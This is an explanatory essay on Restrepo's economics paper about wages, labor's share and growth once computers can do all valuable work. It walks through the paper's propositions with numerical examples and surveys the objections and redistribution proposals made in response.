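# Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed": human work, wages and growth after AGI

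## The paper, its assumptions and the two kinds of work

In *We Won't Be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues that once computers can do every kind of economically valuable work, an economy grows by adding computing power rather than human skill. People may still work for pay, but in the long run nobody earns more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. Because computing power keeps growing and wages do not, workers' share of national income shrinks toward zero.

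Restrepo works out where wages and growth end up if computing power rises forever, but does not say when they would get there. If workers still took a third of all income in 2100, that alone would not refute the argument. The title comes from the closing lines, where Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, whereas in the world of the model nobody would miss them.

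### From conference draft to book chapter

Restrepo wrote the chapter for a conference on transformative AI that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organization, held at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that the organizers asked contributors to suspend disbelief, assume that AI matching the best human minds exists, and think through the consequences for one area of economics. Restrepo therefore doesn't address whether such AI is likely.

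Restrepo discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the AI company, since May 9, 2025. Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, describes it as a panel of ten economic thinkers who advise the company on AI's effects on labor markets and growth. Korinek, one of the book's editors, is also a member. Anyone can check the derivations, so if the connection matters, it matters in the choice of premises.

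In his draft of July 4, 2025, Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "accessory" work. Growth depends on bottleneck work but can continue without more accessory work. In the version of October 3, two weeks after the conference, he renames accessory work "supplementary" but keeps the definition. The editors call the two kinds "essential" and "accessory" in their introduction.

Participants had also objected to "bottleneck", a word Restrepo kept. The economist Andrey Fradkin, who attended the conference, discussed the objection in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of the podcast he hosts with Seth Benzell. Fradkin said one of the key comments was to rename the term. Most people there took a bottleneck to be a step in some present-day process that AI cannot complete by itself, such as when a human has to supply a bank account number. Restrepo's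 example was AI exploring space. The two meanings conflict, because a bottleneck in the everyday sense still needs a human, while bottleneck work in Restrepo's sense ends up being done by computers. Another chapter in the same volume, by Benjamin Jones, describes bottlenecks of a third sort: physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption. Benzell liked Restrepo's word and thought the conference had been unfair to it.

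Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed" is chapter 9 of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek, 2026), from the University of Chicago Press. The NBER also issued it as Working Paper 34423. The fullest version is dated October 22, 2025, and the NBER still labels the chapter a preliminary draft on its page. A bookseller's listing gave September 21, 2026 as the hardback's publication date.

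### How work becomes output

The model begins with a long list of all the kinds of work that produce anything of value. Either people or computers can do each kind, and their contributions add up:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of some kind of work that gets done, L is the human labor devoted to it, and Q is the compute devoted to it, in computations per unit of time. One person produces one unit of work, and α is the amount of compute it takes to match one person. If α is 5 for bookkeeping, then ten bookkeepers and 50 units of compute together do 20 units of bookkeeping. If computers cannot do the task, α is infinite and only human labor adds to X.

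The economy has a limited amount of compute (Q) to divide among its tasks, and each worker can do only the tasks that fit their skill. Restrepo lets a skill cover anywhere from one task to all of them.

A production function, F, then turns all these amounts of work into output. Restrepo assumes very little about F. More work of any kind raises output, but each addition raises it by less, and F has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. In Restrepo's conference slides, F gives "output or utility", so it covers what people want as well as what factories can make. Whether a kind of work holds back growth can therefore depend on tastes as much as on engineering.

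The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market each input is paid that amount. The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers as wages, which Benzell puts at about 60 percent today.

Within a single task, then, a person and α units of compute are interchangeable. If the economy needs both people and computers, the reason must lie in F, which describes how one kind of work makes another more valuable.

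### The two premises

Restrepo's first premise is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines in purely economic terms. For every kind of work, α becomes finite by some date and then settles at a final value above zero. AGI in this sense is knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of work. It need not be smarter than people or improve itself.

The second premise is that compute, though finite at any moment, grows without bound. As evidence, Restrepo cites the growth in the combined capacity of the world's computers, from about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007 and an estimated 10²¹ today. A speculative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the long-run ceiling at 10⁵⁴. Any ceiling means that compute cannot literally grow without bound, but the results only require it to become large enough, whether or not it grows exponentially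 or at any other particular speed. The model also takes the growth of compute as given and leaves out who pays for the chips.

Restrepo defends the claim that AGI can do "every kind of work" against the two objections readers are most likely to raise. The objection about physical work is easier to answer. Computers can control machines, so for physical tasks, Q stands for a bundle of computation and the energy needed to act on the world. Benzell suggests thinking of this bundle as robots.

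A finite α is harder to defend for social work, because many people would say that nothing can replace a therapist's empathy. Restrepo answers that enough quantity can make up for a defect in quality. Suppose an AI system performs as well as the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires, and is available at any hour with all its capacity devoted to that one person's anxieties. If the patient would not still insist on a human, and a parent would not refuse a sick child a far better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch, then the human touch makes α high but still finite.

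The examples are well chosen because people see therapists and doctors largely to get better, and better results can outweigh a colder manner. The argument is much weaker where customers are paying specifically for a human, as at a football match. Restrepo offers it as a plausible reading of such cases and doesn't claim to prove that α is finite for all of them.

Premise 1 concerns only what is feasible. The superhuman therapist might need so much compute that nobody would ever run it, because the same compute would produce more elsewhere. Human therapists would then keep the work. Restrepo stresses this difference between what computers could do and what is worth having them do, which is why an economy can meet the definition of having AGI and still have human jobs.

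### Bottleneck and accessory work

The two kinds of work differ in what happens to them as output grows without limit. A kind of work is a bottleneck if, on every path along which output grows without limit, either

1. the amount of that work grows without limit, or
2. its marginal product grows without limit.

A kind of work is accessory if output can grow without limit along at least one path while both the amount of that work and its marginal product stay bounded. The two definitions are negations of each other, so every kind of work meets exactly one of them.

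A growing economy must either keep getting more bottleneck work done or pay an ever higher price for it. Restrepo's list of possible bottlenecks includes producing energy, logistics and delivery, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, national defense, and feeding and sheltering people. The examples of accessory work are arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges, and academic economics, which Restrepo doubts will become ever more valuable. The July draft also listed religious and civic organizations and groups that preserve nature, but the October version does not. Restrepo calls all of these illustrations and says the real boundary between bottleneck and accessory work will depend on future tastes, technology and dangers.

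The lists are rough illustrations, guided by whether people would regard a shortage as a crisis, which is not what the formal definition is about. A population of fixed size eats roughly the same amount however rich it becomes, so farm work need not expand forever, and nothing obvious forces its price to rise forever either. Farm work therefore looks accessory under the formal definition, though no economy could do without it. Fradkin makes the same point about satiation using live music, of which the world needs only so much. But satiation does not fit the model. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the comment published with the chapter, list it among the things that constant returns to scale excludes.

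Both definitions are about tasks and neither mentions who performs them, so Restrepo has to prove that computers will take over the bottlenecks. Benzell at one point described the distinction as whether the economy needs humans in the limit, and Fradkin corrected him on air.

### What it takes for work to be accessory

Benzell also described the two kinds of work in terms of the elasticity of substitution, economists' usual measure of how easily one input replaces another. Below 1, the inputs mainly complement each other, as peanut butter and jelly do. Above 1, they mainly substitute for each other. On Benzell's reading, bottleneck work has an elasticity of 1 or less, and accessory work has an elasticity above 1.

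That does not match the definitions. Take any production function whose elasticity is a constant, σ. The marginal product of a task is then

a · (Y/X)^(1/σ)

where Y is output, X is the amount of the task and a is a fixed weight. Hold X still and let Y grow. For any finite σ, the marginal product grows without limit, and that makes the task a bottleneck. (If σ is below 1, output cannot grow without limit while X stands still, so X has to grow and the task is a bottleneck anyway.) Under a constant elasticity, the only accessory tasks are those for which other work is a perfect substitute, with σ infinite.

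For a task to be accessory without being perfectly replaceable, its marginal product has to level off. A simple function with this property is

F = X₁ + X₁·X₂/(X₁ + X₂)

Work of type 1 (X₁) produces output by itself and also in combination with work of type 2 (X₂). The output from the combination never exceeds X₂, however large X₁ becomes. The marginal product of X₂ is (X₁/(X₁ + X₂))², which tends to 1 as X₁ grows. So X₂ is accessory. X₁ is a bottleneck because total output never exceeds twice X₁.

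The table holds X₂ at 10 and shows its marginal product as X₁ grows, for this function and for two with constant elasticity.

| X₁ | √(X₁·X₂), elasticity 1 | (√X₁ + √X₂)², elasticity 2 | X₁ + X₁·X₂/(X₁ + X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 11 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 101 | 0.9998 |

Benzell's reading and Restrepo's differ on the middle function. Its elasticity is above 1 and output could grow with no X₂ at all, but X₂ is still a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition because its price rises forever. Benzell's rule instead uses X₂'s share of output, which vanishes over time, falling from a half to about 1 percent over the range of the table. The July draft blurred this distinction with a remark that a bottleneck whose supply failed to expand would capture "an expanding share of output". The October version drops the phrase.

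The last function makes it hard to sort today's jobs by measuring elasticities. When X₁ and X₂ are equal, its elasticity is about 0.83, so an economist measuring it there would class the two as complements and might well call X₂ a bottleneck. But when X₁ is a hundred times X₂, the elasticity is about 50, which makes them strong substitutes.

Thompson and colleagues go further, with a family of production functions in which every task is accessory. They define output Y by the condition that the sum of K(X/Y) over all tasks equals 1, where K is an increasing, concave function with a finite slope at zero. If one task grows while the rest stay fixed, X/Y for each of the others falls toward zero, and the finite slope keeps their marginal products bounded. (With a constant elasticity above 1, K is a power function whose slope at zero is infinite, so those marginal products grow without bound.)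 Such an economy has no bottleneck work. It can grow while any one task stays fixed, as long as some other task grows, but it cannot grow if they all stay fixed. So even though each accessory task can stay fixed individually, the economy may not be able to grow with all of them fixed at once.

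## How the model ties wages to compute and takes labor's share to zero

An economy with only two tasks can illustrate the argument. Output is Y = √(X₁·X₂), so neither task produces anything without the other, and both are bottlenecks. A hundred people can do only task 1, and another hundred can do only task 2. Without AI, output is √(100·100) = 100, and each worker earns their marginal product, 0.5.

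After AGI arrives, matching a worker takes 1 unit of compute in task 1 (α₁ = 1) and 4 units in task 2 (α₂ = 4). The economy has 9,900 units of compute.

### Why computers take on every bottleneck

In Restrepo's Proposition 1, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some accessory work entirely to people. "Automates" here means that computers do at least part of the work, so people may still do the rest.

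The proof starts from the fact that output grows without limit. The economy could always divide its compute, Q, evenly among all tasks. With constant returns to scale, doubling Q would then double output. The best use of compute yields at least as much as an even split, so output grows at least in proportion to Q.

By definition, the amount or the marginal product of any bottleneck task must also grow without limit. If the amount does, computers must be doing some of the task, because the number of people is fixed. If the marginal product does, it eventually exceeds the value of the compute needed to do the task, because the marginal product of compute does not rise once every α has settled. Moving compute into the task then raises output, so a competitive economy moves it there.

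This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which trading partners gain when each specializes in what it does relatively best. Restrepo borrows an image from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which people trade with "a country of geniuses in a data center". In Restrepo's slides, the principle would seem to imply that AI makes the bread and people make the wine.

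In the two-task economy, computers are relatively better at task 1. Full specialization would put all 9,900 units of compute there and leave task 2 to its 100 workers, for an output of √(10,000·100) = 1,000. Using compute in both tasks yields 2,600. With full specialization, task 2 would be so scarce relative to task 1 that one more unit of it would add 5 to output, while taking the necessary 4 units of compute away from task 1 would reduce output by only 0.2.

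In Ricardo's original example of two countries and two goods, as Restrepo points out, only one country has to specialize. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, and the small country specializes. Humanity is in the small country's position, and comparative advantage still decides which jobs people do. Anyone able to do both tasks would choose task 2, where a worker saves 4 units of compute instead of 1.

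### One pool of compute and labor

Once computers work in both tasks, a worker in task 2 is worth 4 units of compute, which the economy can use in either task. In effect, the economy has 9,900 + 100·1 + 100·4 = 10,400 units of a single resource. Output is highest when half goes to each task. That gives 5,200 units of task 1 and 1,300 of task 2, so output is √(5,200·1,300) = 2,600.

With constant returns, output is proportional to the size of the pool. When all work is a bottleneck, Proposition 2 therefore says that output converges to

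Y = A·(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s))

H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), their compute-equivalent units, is the most compute it would take to replace one of them in any task the skill allows. A is the output that one more unit of compute yields, which is 0.25 in the example. The original production function multiplied labor and compute together, but now they are added. The same happens for any F that meets Restrepo's assumptions.

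If people keep some accessory work to themselves, their contribution enters as a separate term:

Y = A·(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s)) + N

The sum now covers only people who compete with computers in their skill's most compute-intensive work. N is the contribution of everyone else, which is always less than A times their CEU. In Restrepo's July draft, each of these other workers made a fixed contribution, but in the October version N can depend on how many of them there are.

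These results describe a limit, but an economy can reach it early. In the two-task example, the formula holds exactly when Q is above 300, the point at which using compute in task 2 first becomes worthwhile.

In the long run, output therefore grows at the same rate as compute, with no other technical progress needed (Proposition 3). Benzell recognized this as an AK model, in which output is a constant times the stock of capital. Growth in such a model depends on how much of its income a society saves and reinvests, so Benzell argues that anyone who cares about an automated future should care about the national saving rate.

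### What people earn

In Proposition 4, a worker who competes with computers earns A·CEU, the value of the compute the worker saves. In the example, workers earn 0.25·1 = 0.25 in task 1 and 0.25·4 = 1 in task 2.

Wages are tied to A, the value of a unit of compute, and both level off above zero as compute becomes abundant. An input usually loses value as its supply grows, because the inputs it works with stay scarce. But once computers can expand every bottleneck, no scarce input limits what compute can produce. Doubling compute then doubles the output it produces, so the value of each unit stops falling.

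Fradkin doubted that people could contribute anything to such production. He asked what a human, who also has to eat, would do in an automated chip factory. This is a good objection, because the model simply assumes that people can contribute. In X = L + Q/α, one person adds as much work beside a million machines as alone. If people got in the machines' way, they could earn nothing in bottleneck work, and only accessory work would pay. Proposition 4 also doesn't guarantee that A·CEU covers the cost of living.

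Accessory work that isn't automated pays less than A·CEU. In the previous section's example, F = X₁ + X₁·X₂/(X₁ + X₂) with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 4, A tends to 1 as compute in task 1 grows. Replacing a worker in task 2 with compute then means giving up about 4 units of output, while that worker's marginal product tends to only 1. Automating task 2 would therefore lower output, so people keep doing it, and their wage tends to 1, below the cap of 4.

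People keep this job because its wage is low. In the July draft, Restrepo explains that computers don't do such work because there are already too many workers to do it. Computers would start doing it if the wage rose above the cap, or if the work took little enough compute. With α₂ = 0.5 instead of 4, computers would also do task 2, and its workers would earn about 0.54.

In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, *Fortune* editor Lichtenberg (2026) writes that most human work will survive for this reason. Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is inessential to growth and may never be automated. How much work survives depends on how much of it is accessory and how much compute it would take to match that work.

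### Labor's share and the title's claim

Proposition 5 is that labor's share of income tends to zero as compute grows. Wages in the two-task economy total 100·0.25 + 100·1 = 125, or 4.8 percent of the output of 2,600. With ten times as much compute, output rises to 24,875 but wages still total 125, so labor's share falls to 0.5 percent.

Wages had already reached these levels when Q was 300. Output was 200 at that point, and labor received 62.5 percent of it, close to its share in today's economies. As Q rises further, wages stay at these levels while output grows, so labor's share falls.

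The example also quantifies the title's claim that we won't be missed. Suppose half the workers in each task quit. Without AI, output falls from 100 to 50, a loss of 50 percent. With AGI and 9,900 units of compute, it falls from 2,600 to 2,537.5, a loss of 2.4 percent. The workers who quit contributed more with AGI, 62.5 units against 50, but the percentage loss is smaller because the economy is 26 times the size.

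In his July draft, Restrepo puts the claim more starkly, writing that "no one would notice". People would notice a fall of 2.4 percent, which is a recession. With ten times the compute, the loss is 0.25 percent, and it keeps shrinking as compute grows.

### Why cheaper AI does not drive wages to zero

Even if the cost of AI caps wages and keeps falling, wages need not fall to zero, because they also depend on what happens to the value of compute.

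Suppose better algorithms cut every α tenfold, to 0.1 in task 1 and 0.4 in task 2. A unit of compute now does ten times as much work, so A rises from 0.25 to 2.5. Wages stay at 2.5·0.1 = 0.25 and 2.5·0.4 = 1. Output rises to 24,875, the same as if the economy had ten times as much compute.

A worker is worse off when the α of their own task falls relative to the others. If α₂ alone drops from 4 to 1, A doubles to 0.5. The wage in task 2 falls from 1 to 0.5, and the wage in task 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

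*Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) also rejects the idea that easily copied AI agents drive wages to zero, and derives a similar wage ceiling in dollars. This ceiling is the compute needed for an hour of an agent's work times the rental price of that compute, adjusted for how productive a human is relative to the agent. Zhu puts the cost of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about $2 an hour. If an agent needs one H100 to match a human, the human can earn at most $2 an hour at that work, and halving the compute needed would halve that limit.

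Wages stay constant in Restrepo's model because the price of compute, A, adjusts, whereas Zhu's calculation holds that price fixed. Zhu's assumption is reasonable for one occupation, since a more efficient AI paralegal will hardly change the world price of chips, but it fails when AI becomes more efficient at everything. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by May 2026 the rental price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, amid tight supply. A few months of high demand is weak evidence about a long-run limit, but it shows that compute can become more expensive while AI improves.

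### How large human compute is

To give a sense of magnitudes, Restrepo compares the world's computers with its brains. Labor's share can be no larger than the share of human compute in the total:

Σ CEU·H / (Q + Σ CEU·H)

Restrepo uses estimates of how many operations per second (flops) a human brain performs as a proxy for CEU. The estimates range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ when the chapter first mentions them and from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in the calculation of labor's share. The wider range gives a total of 8×10²⁴ to 8×10²⁷ flops for 8 billion people.

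Restrepo's figure for the world's compute today, 10²¹ flops, is based on a count of graphics and AI chips from early 2023. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so 20 million of them come to about 4×10²² flops, or about 40 times Restrepo's figure.

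| World compute (flops) | Ceiling on labor's share, 10¹⁵ flops per brain | Ceiling on labor's share, 10¹⁸ flops per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for today) | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 4×10²² (AI chips sold by end of 2025) | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 10²⁵ | 44% | 99.9% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10⁵⁴ (far limit) | 8×10⁻²⁸% | 8×10⁻²⁵% |

At today's level of compute, the ceiling has almost no effect. The computing power of the world's AI chips would have to grow 200-fold to match the low estimate for all human brains combined, and 200,000-fold to match the high one. If it tripled every year, roughly the pace Epoch AI expects for 2026, it would reach the low estimate in about five years and the high one in about eleven. Even then, the ceiling would apply only if computers were already doing all bottleneck work.

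Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ flops as the computing power of "all human brains combined". That is the high estimate for a single brain, so the total is too low by a factor of 8 billion. If Lichtenberg's figure were right, labor's share would be at most 0.1 percent even with Restrepo's 10²¹ flops of compute.

Brain flops are a poor stand-in for CEU, which measures the compute an AI system needs to match a worker, because AI systems do not simulate brains. Zhu assumes that a leading AI model needs half an hour to two hours on an H100 to do an hour of senior knowledge work, and that a small model needs three minutes of chip time to do an hour of simpler work. One H100 runs at about 2×10¹⁵ flops, which is near the bottom of the brain range, and the small model's requirement is below that range. Work that depends on human warmth might need far more flops than a brain performs. Li and Bye (2026), in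 *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

The compute requirement also changes over time, even though human brains do not. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Flops are also an unreliable measure of what chips can do. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. None of this changes the limit, since any finite CEU becomes negligible as Q grows without bound, but it means the table can't be used to date the decline.

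### When computers also do science

So far, technology has stood still once every α has settled. Restrepo then adds a level of technology, Z, that multiplies output. Scientific work raises Z at the rate

growth of Z = G / Z^β

where G combines the kinds of scientific work as F combines the kinds of production, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. Restrepo assumes here that all work is a bottleneck and that compute grows at a constant rate, g_Q.

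In older growth models of this type, research depends on the number of scientists, so growth depends on population. With AGI, computers take on all the scientific bottlenecks, and G grows in proportion to compute (Proposition 9). For Z to grow steadily, Z^β has to keep pace with Q, so Z grows at g_Q/β. Output gains both from better technology and from more compute, and Proposition 10 gives its growth rate as

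g_Y = g_Q·(1 + 1/β)

If compute grows 10 percent a year and β is 2, technology grows 5 percent and output 15 percent, even with a shrinking population.

In the model, growth keeps accelerating only if growth in compute does too. Benzell found this reassuring, but Fradkin did not, because steady exponential growth can still be extremely fast and the model does not rule out an AI building an automated factory and tripling itself within a week.

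The result also depends on compute growing at the same rate however rich the economy becomes. Suppose instead that the economy spends a fixed share of its output on new computers at a constant price. More compute then raises output, which pays for more compute, while better technology speeds up both. Together, the two growth equations imply that the yearly increase in Z is proportional to Z², so Z reaches infinity in finite time. The assumption about compute therefore prevents an explosion. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to build models in which economic decisions determine how much compute is produced.

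Proposition 11 gives the best long-run share of compute for science:

λ* = g_Q / (βρ + (1 + β)·γ·g_Q)

Here ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises over time. With g_Q at 10 percent, β = 2, ρ at 2 percent and γ = 1, science gets 29 percent of compute. Any constant split that gives some compute to both science and production leads to the same long-run growth rate, so the choice of split affects only the level of output in the long run. In this example, growth would fall to 5 percent if all compute went to science and to 10 percent if it all went to production.

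An economy whose science lags behind its computing power should start by devoting a larger share of that power to science and reduce the share over time. Restrepo notes in the slides that demand from "killer apps" such as science may keep AI out of the rest of the economy for a while.

Science also changes what happens to wages, though Restrepo does not spell this out. With a share λ of compute going to science, output in equation (3) of the chapter is

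Y = Z·A·((1 − λ)·Q + Σ CEU·H)

A production worker's marginal product is now Z·A·CEU, which grows as fast as Z, at g_Q/β. In the example, wages rise 5 percent a year forever, doubling about every 14 years. Labor's share still goes to zero because output rises 15 percent a year. Stagnant wages therefore come from holding technology fixed, but wages grow more slowly than output even with scientific progress.

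## Do workers as a group end up better off?

Workers could receive a shrinking share of a growing economy and still earn more than before. In Proposition 6, Restrepo proves that workers as a group never earn less than they would in an economy without AI. This result holds at every date after AI arrives, so it doesn't require compute to grow forever. The results on wages and labor's share describe the limit as compute keeps growing.

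### The no-AGI zone

In the proof, a small group of workers leaves the AI economy and produces things as people did before. The group includes the same fraction of the workers with each skill. With constant returns to scale, a group with 1 percent of the workforce produces 1 percent of the old output, all of which went to wages before computers did any work.

When these people leave, the AI economy loses their marginal product, which equals their current wages. A competitive economy already arranges production so that no change can raise total output, so this loss must be at least as large as what they produce after leaving. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as they were before AI.

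Total wages in the previous section's two-task economy were 100 without AI and 125 with it. One worker from each task would together produce √(1·1) = 1 in a no-AGI zone, but they earn 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 in the AI economy.

Total wages have a floor because people could turn their backs on AI and recreate their own economy. Fradkin called this "a ridiculous argument", but the proof doesn't require anyone to actually leave. The floor applies only to the total. In the example, the task 1 wage halves from 0.5 to 0.25, and those workers could not get the old wage back by leaving. They would need partners from task 2, who now earn 1 in the AI economy. A pair that left would produce only 1, so paying the partner that much would leave nothing for the task 1 worker.

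The group's gain can also be zero. In this economy, total wages settle at

50·(√(α₂/α₁) + √(α₁/α₂))

This equals 100 if both tasks take the same amount of compute, and it rises as the two amounts move further apart. Workers gain as trading partners do, from differences in relative cost. If matching a person's work took the same amount of compute in every task, total wages would be the same as without AI, however rich the economy became.

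### Today's economy is already partly automated

Proposition 6 compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that workers may not gain from automating the rest. They cite Autor and Thompson, who found that wages have fallen when machines took over mainly the most expert parts of a job.

Suppose computers can do task 1 but nobody knows how to make them do task 2, and the economy already has 9,900 units of compute. Then researchers work out how to do task 2 with 4 units of compute per worker.

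| Stage | Output | Wage in task 1 | Wage in task 2 | Total wages | Income from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Computers can do task 1 only | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 505 | 495 |
| Computers can do both tasks | 2,600 | 0.25 | 1 | 125 | 2,475 |

The second breakthrough multiplies output by 2.6 and cuts total wages by three quarters. Workers as a group still earn more than the original 100, as Proposition 6 implies, but far less than the 505 they earned just before the breakthrough.

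When Restrepo's proof starts from the middle row, it guarantees only that wages plus the income from the original stock of compute cannot fall. This is because a zone that reproduced that economy would need its computers as well as its workers, and the computers now have better uses. The combined income rises from 1,000 to 2,600, but 2,475 of it goes to the computers' owners.

The baseline also explains why Restrepo appears to contradict *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, in which Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages "collapse" at full automation. They measure the fall from the peak that wages reach during automation, whereas Restrepo measures the change from the starting point. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, capital can replace labor one for one in every task that machines can do. For a given amount of capital, automation first raises wages, because labor is scarce in the remaining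 tasks, and later lowers them. With fixed technology, wages fall back to the level of an economy with no automation, which is the case where Restrepo's workers gain nothing.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

Restrepo distinguishes two extreme paths to AGI. On a compute-binding path, people know how to automate a task before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. On an algorithm-binding path, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone discovers how. He assumes for both paths that all work is a bottleneck and that using more compute in some tasks raises the value of labor in others.

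On the compute-binding path, total wages rise continuously (Proposition 7). Suppose the technology to automate both tasks in the two-task economy exists from the start, and compute grows from zero. Computers do only task 1 at first, so its wage falls from 0.5 while the wage in task 2 rises. Total wages rise from 100 to 125 by Q = 300, when computers start doing task 2 as well, and then stay at 125. People who can do several tasks lose them one at a time, starting with the one that takes the least compute. Their wage dips as each task is automated and recovers once they have moved to the remaining tasks.

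On the algorithm-binding path (Proposition 8), a breakthrough can abruptly raise or lower wages. When computers become able to do the last task open to a worker, that worker's wage always drops, because it included a premium for a skill that nothing else could replace.

The more compute the economy has built up by then, the larger the drop. If the breakthrough in task 2 comes before Q reaches 300, total wages do not fall. If it comes when Q is 9,900, they fall by 75 percent, and at 99,900 they fall by 92 percent, from about 1,583 to 125. Workers in a task that resists automation for a long time therefore see a boom and then a worse crash. For Restrepo, how workers can share these risks is a central policy question.

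### Scarce land, energy and materials

Proposition 6 also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Suppose production needs a fixed resource as well, such as land:

Y = √(R·(Q + H))

Here R is 100 units of land, H is 100 workers, and one unit of compute can replace one worker. Without compute, output is 100, and workers and landowners receive 50 each. With 9,900 units of compute, output is 1,000, but total wages fall to 5. Rents rise to 500, and the remaining 495 goes to the owners of compute.

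The no-AGI zone fails here because it needs land. A worker with one unit of land could still produce 1, but renting that land now costs 5. The wage has fallen tenfold and the rent has risen tenfold, so a day's pay rents only a hundredth as much land as it used to, which matters for anyone who has to buy food or housing.

The wage also keeps falling toward zero as compute grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed cost of living. If staying alive costs 0.1, workers can no longer support themselves by working once Q passes 2,400. Korinek and Suh likewise find that fixed factors such as minerals worsen the outlook for wages, and that growth eventually stagnates as wages collapse.

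Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails in this case. One of his two replies is that AGI also helps expand the supply of land and energy. In the example, wages avoid falling only if the resource grows as fast as compute and labor combined. With ten times as much land, total wages would still be only about 16. Energy might keep pace for a long time, but rare earth minerals look harder to expand. Thompson and colleagues mention these minerals and point out that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy, as well as labor, to restore Restrepo's results.

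The other reply is that income from everything except compute still rises. Wages plus rents go from 100 to 505, and Restrepo writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But people own roughly equal amounts of labor, while land ownership is unequal. The income of a worker with one unit of land rises from 1 to 5.05, while that of a worker without land falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Whether workers end up better off therefore depends on how many of them own land.

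### Investment, power and the ownership of compute

Wages also depend on past investment in schools, tools and offices. Restrepo's model contains no capital except compute, so in the model AI cannot draw investment away from people. Benzell thinks such a shift in investment could lower wages, since someone who builds a robot might otherwise have built a computer for a person to use. Suppose training a worker costs 100 and raises the worker's wage by 10 a year. An investor who can earn 5 percent elsewhere would pay for the training, but one who can earn 20 percent from data centers would not. A no-AGI zone could then produce less than the economy did before AGI, because its workers would have less training and worse tools. This objection is strongest during the transition, when returns on compute may be unusually high. Even so, Benzell gave about a 70 percent chance that average real wages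 will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gave 80 percent.

Thompson and colleagues raise a political objection. If shareholders of AI firms become far richer than everyone else, they may gain enough political power to change how the economy distributes income, and workers might no longer receive their marginal product. Restrepo's title suggests a reason to take this seriously. Workers can gain leverage by striking because their absence does economic harm, but that harm shrinks as compute grows.

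Restrepo briefly suggests two remedies. One is to redistribute the gains through a universal income, and the other is to treat compute as a public resource, like land or natural capital, and share its returns widely. In the two-task economy, compute earns 2,475 after the second breakthrough. Transferring 380 of that, about 15 percent, to workers would bring their income back to 505. Dividing all of it equally among the 200 workers would give each about 12.4, roughly 20 times the average wage.

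Korinek and Suh examine slower automation as an alternative and find that it can bring workers significant gains, but it reduces output by a growing fraction. In the table above, keeping computers out of task 2 would also leave workers with 505, but output would be 1,000 instead of 2,600. Redistribution does better if governments can carry it out.

The example understates the cost of redistribution because the model takes the growth of compute as given. Investors who expect a heavy tax on chips may build fewer of them, whereas a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. The comparison with natural resources therefore fits the land in the previous example better than data centers.

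AI companies have started to discuss similar measures. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing in case AI causes unprecedented unemployment, though the company says it is less certain about what to do in that case. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 interventions and favors a strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. Unlike basic income or a negative income tax, a public stake in compute would give people an asset, which could matter if their political influence later declined.

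### What the path to 2030 might look like

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, 2026) models three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, without giving their probabilities. In the model, AI takes over a growing part of cognitive work, such as office and sales jobs, while people keep physical work.

The table multiplies its GDP figures by the labor shares in i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*. The result is workers' total income, relative to a 2030 without AI in which labor's share is 60 percent.

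| Scenario | GDP | Labor's share | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 59.4% | +0.6% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | +1.3% |
| Extreme | +32% | 45.2% | −0.6% |

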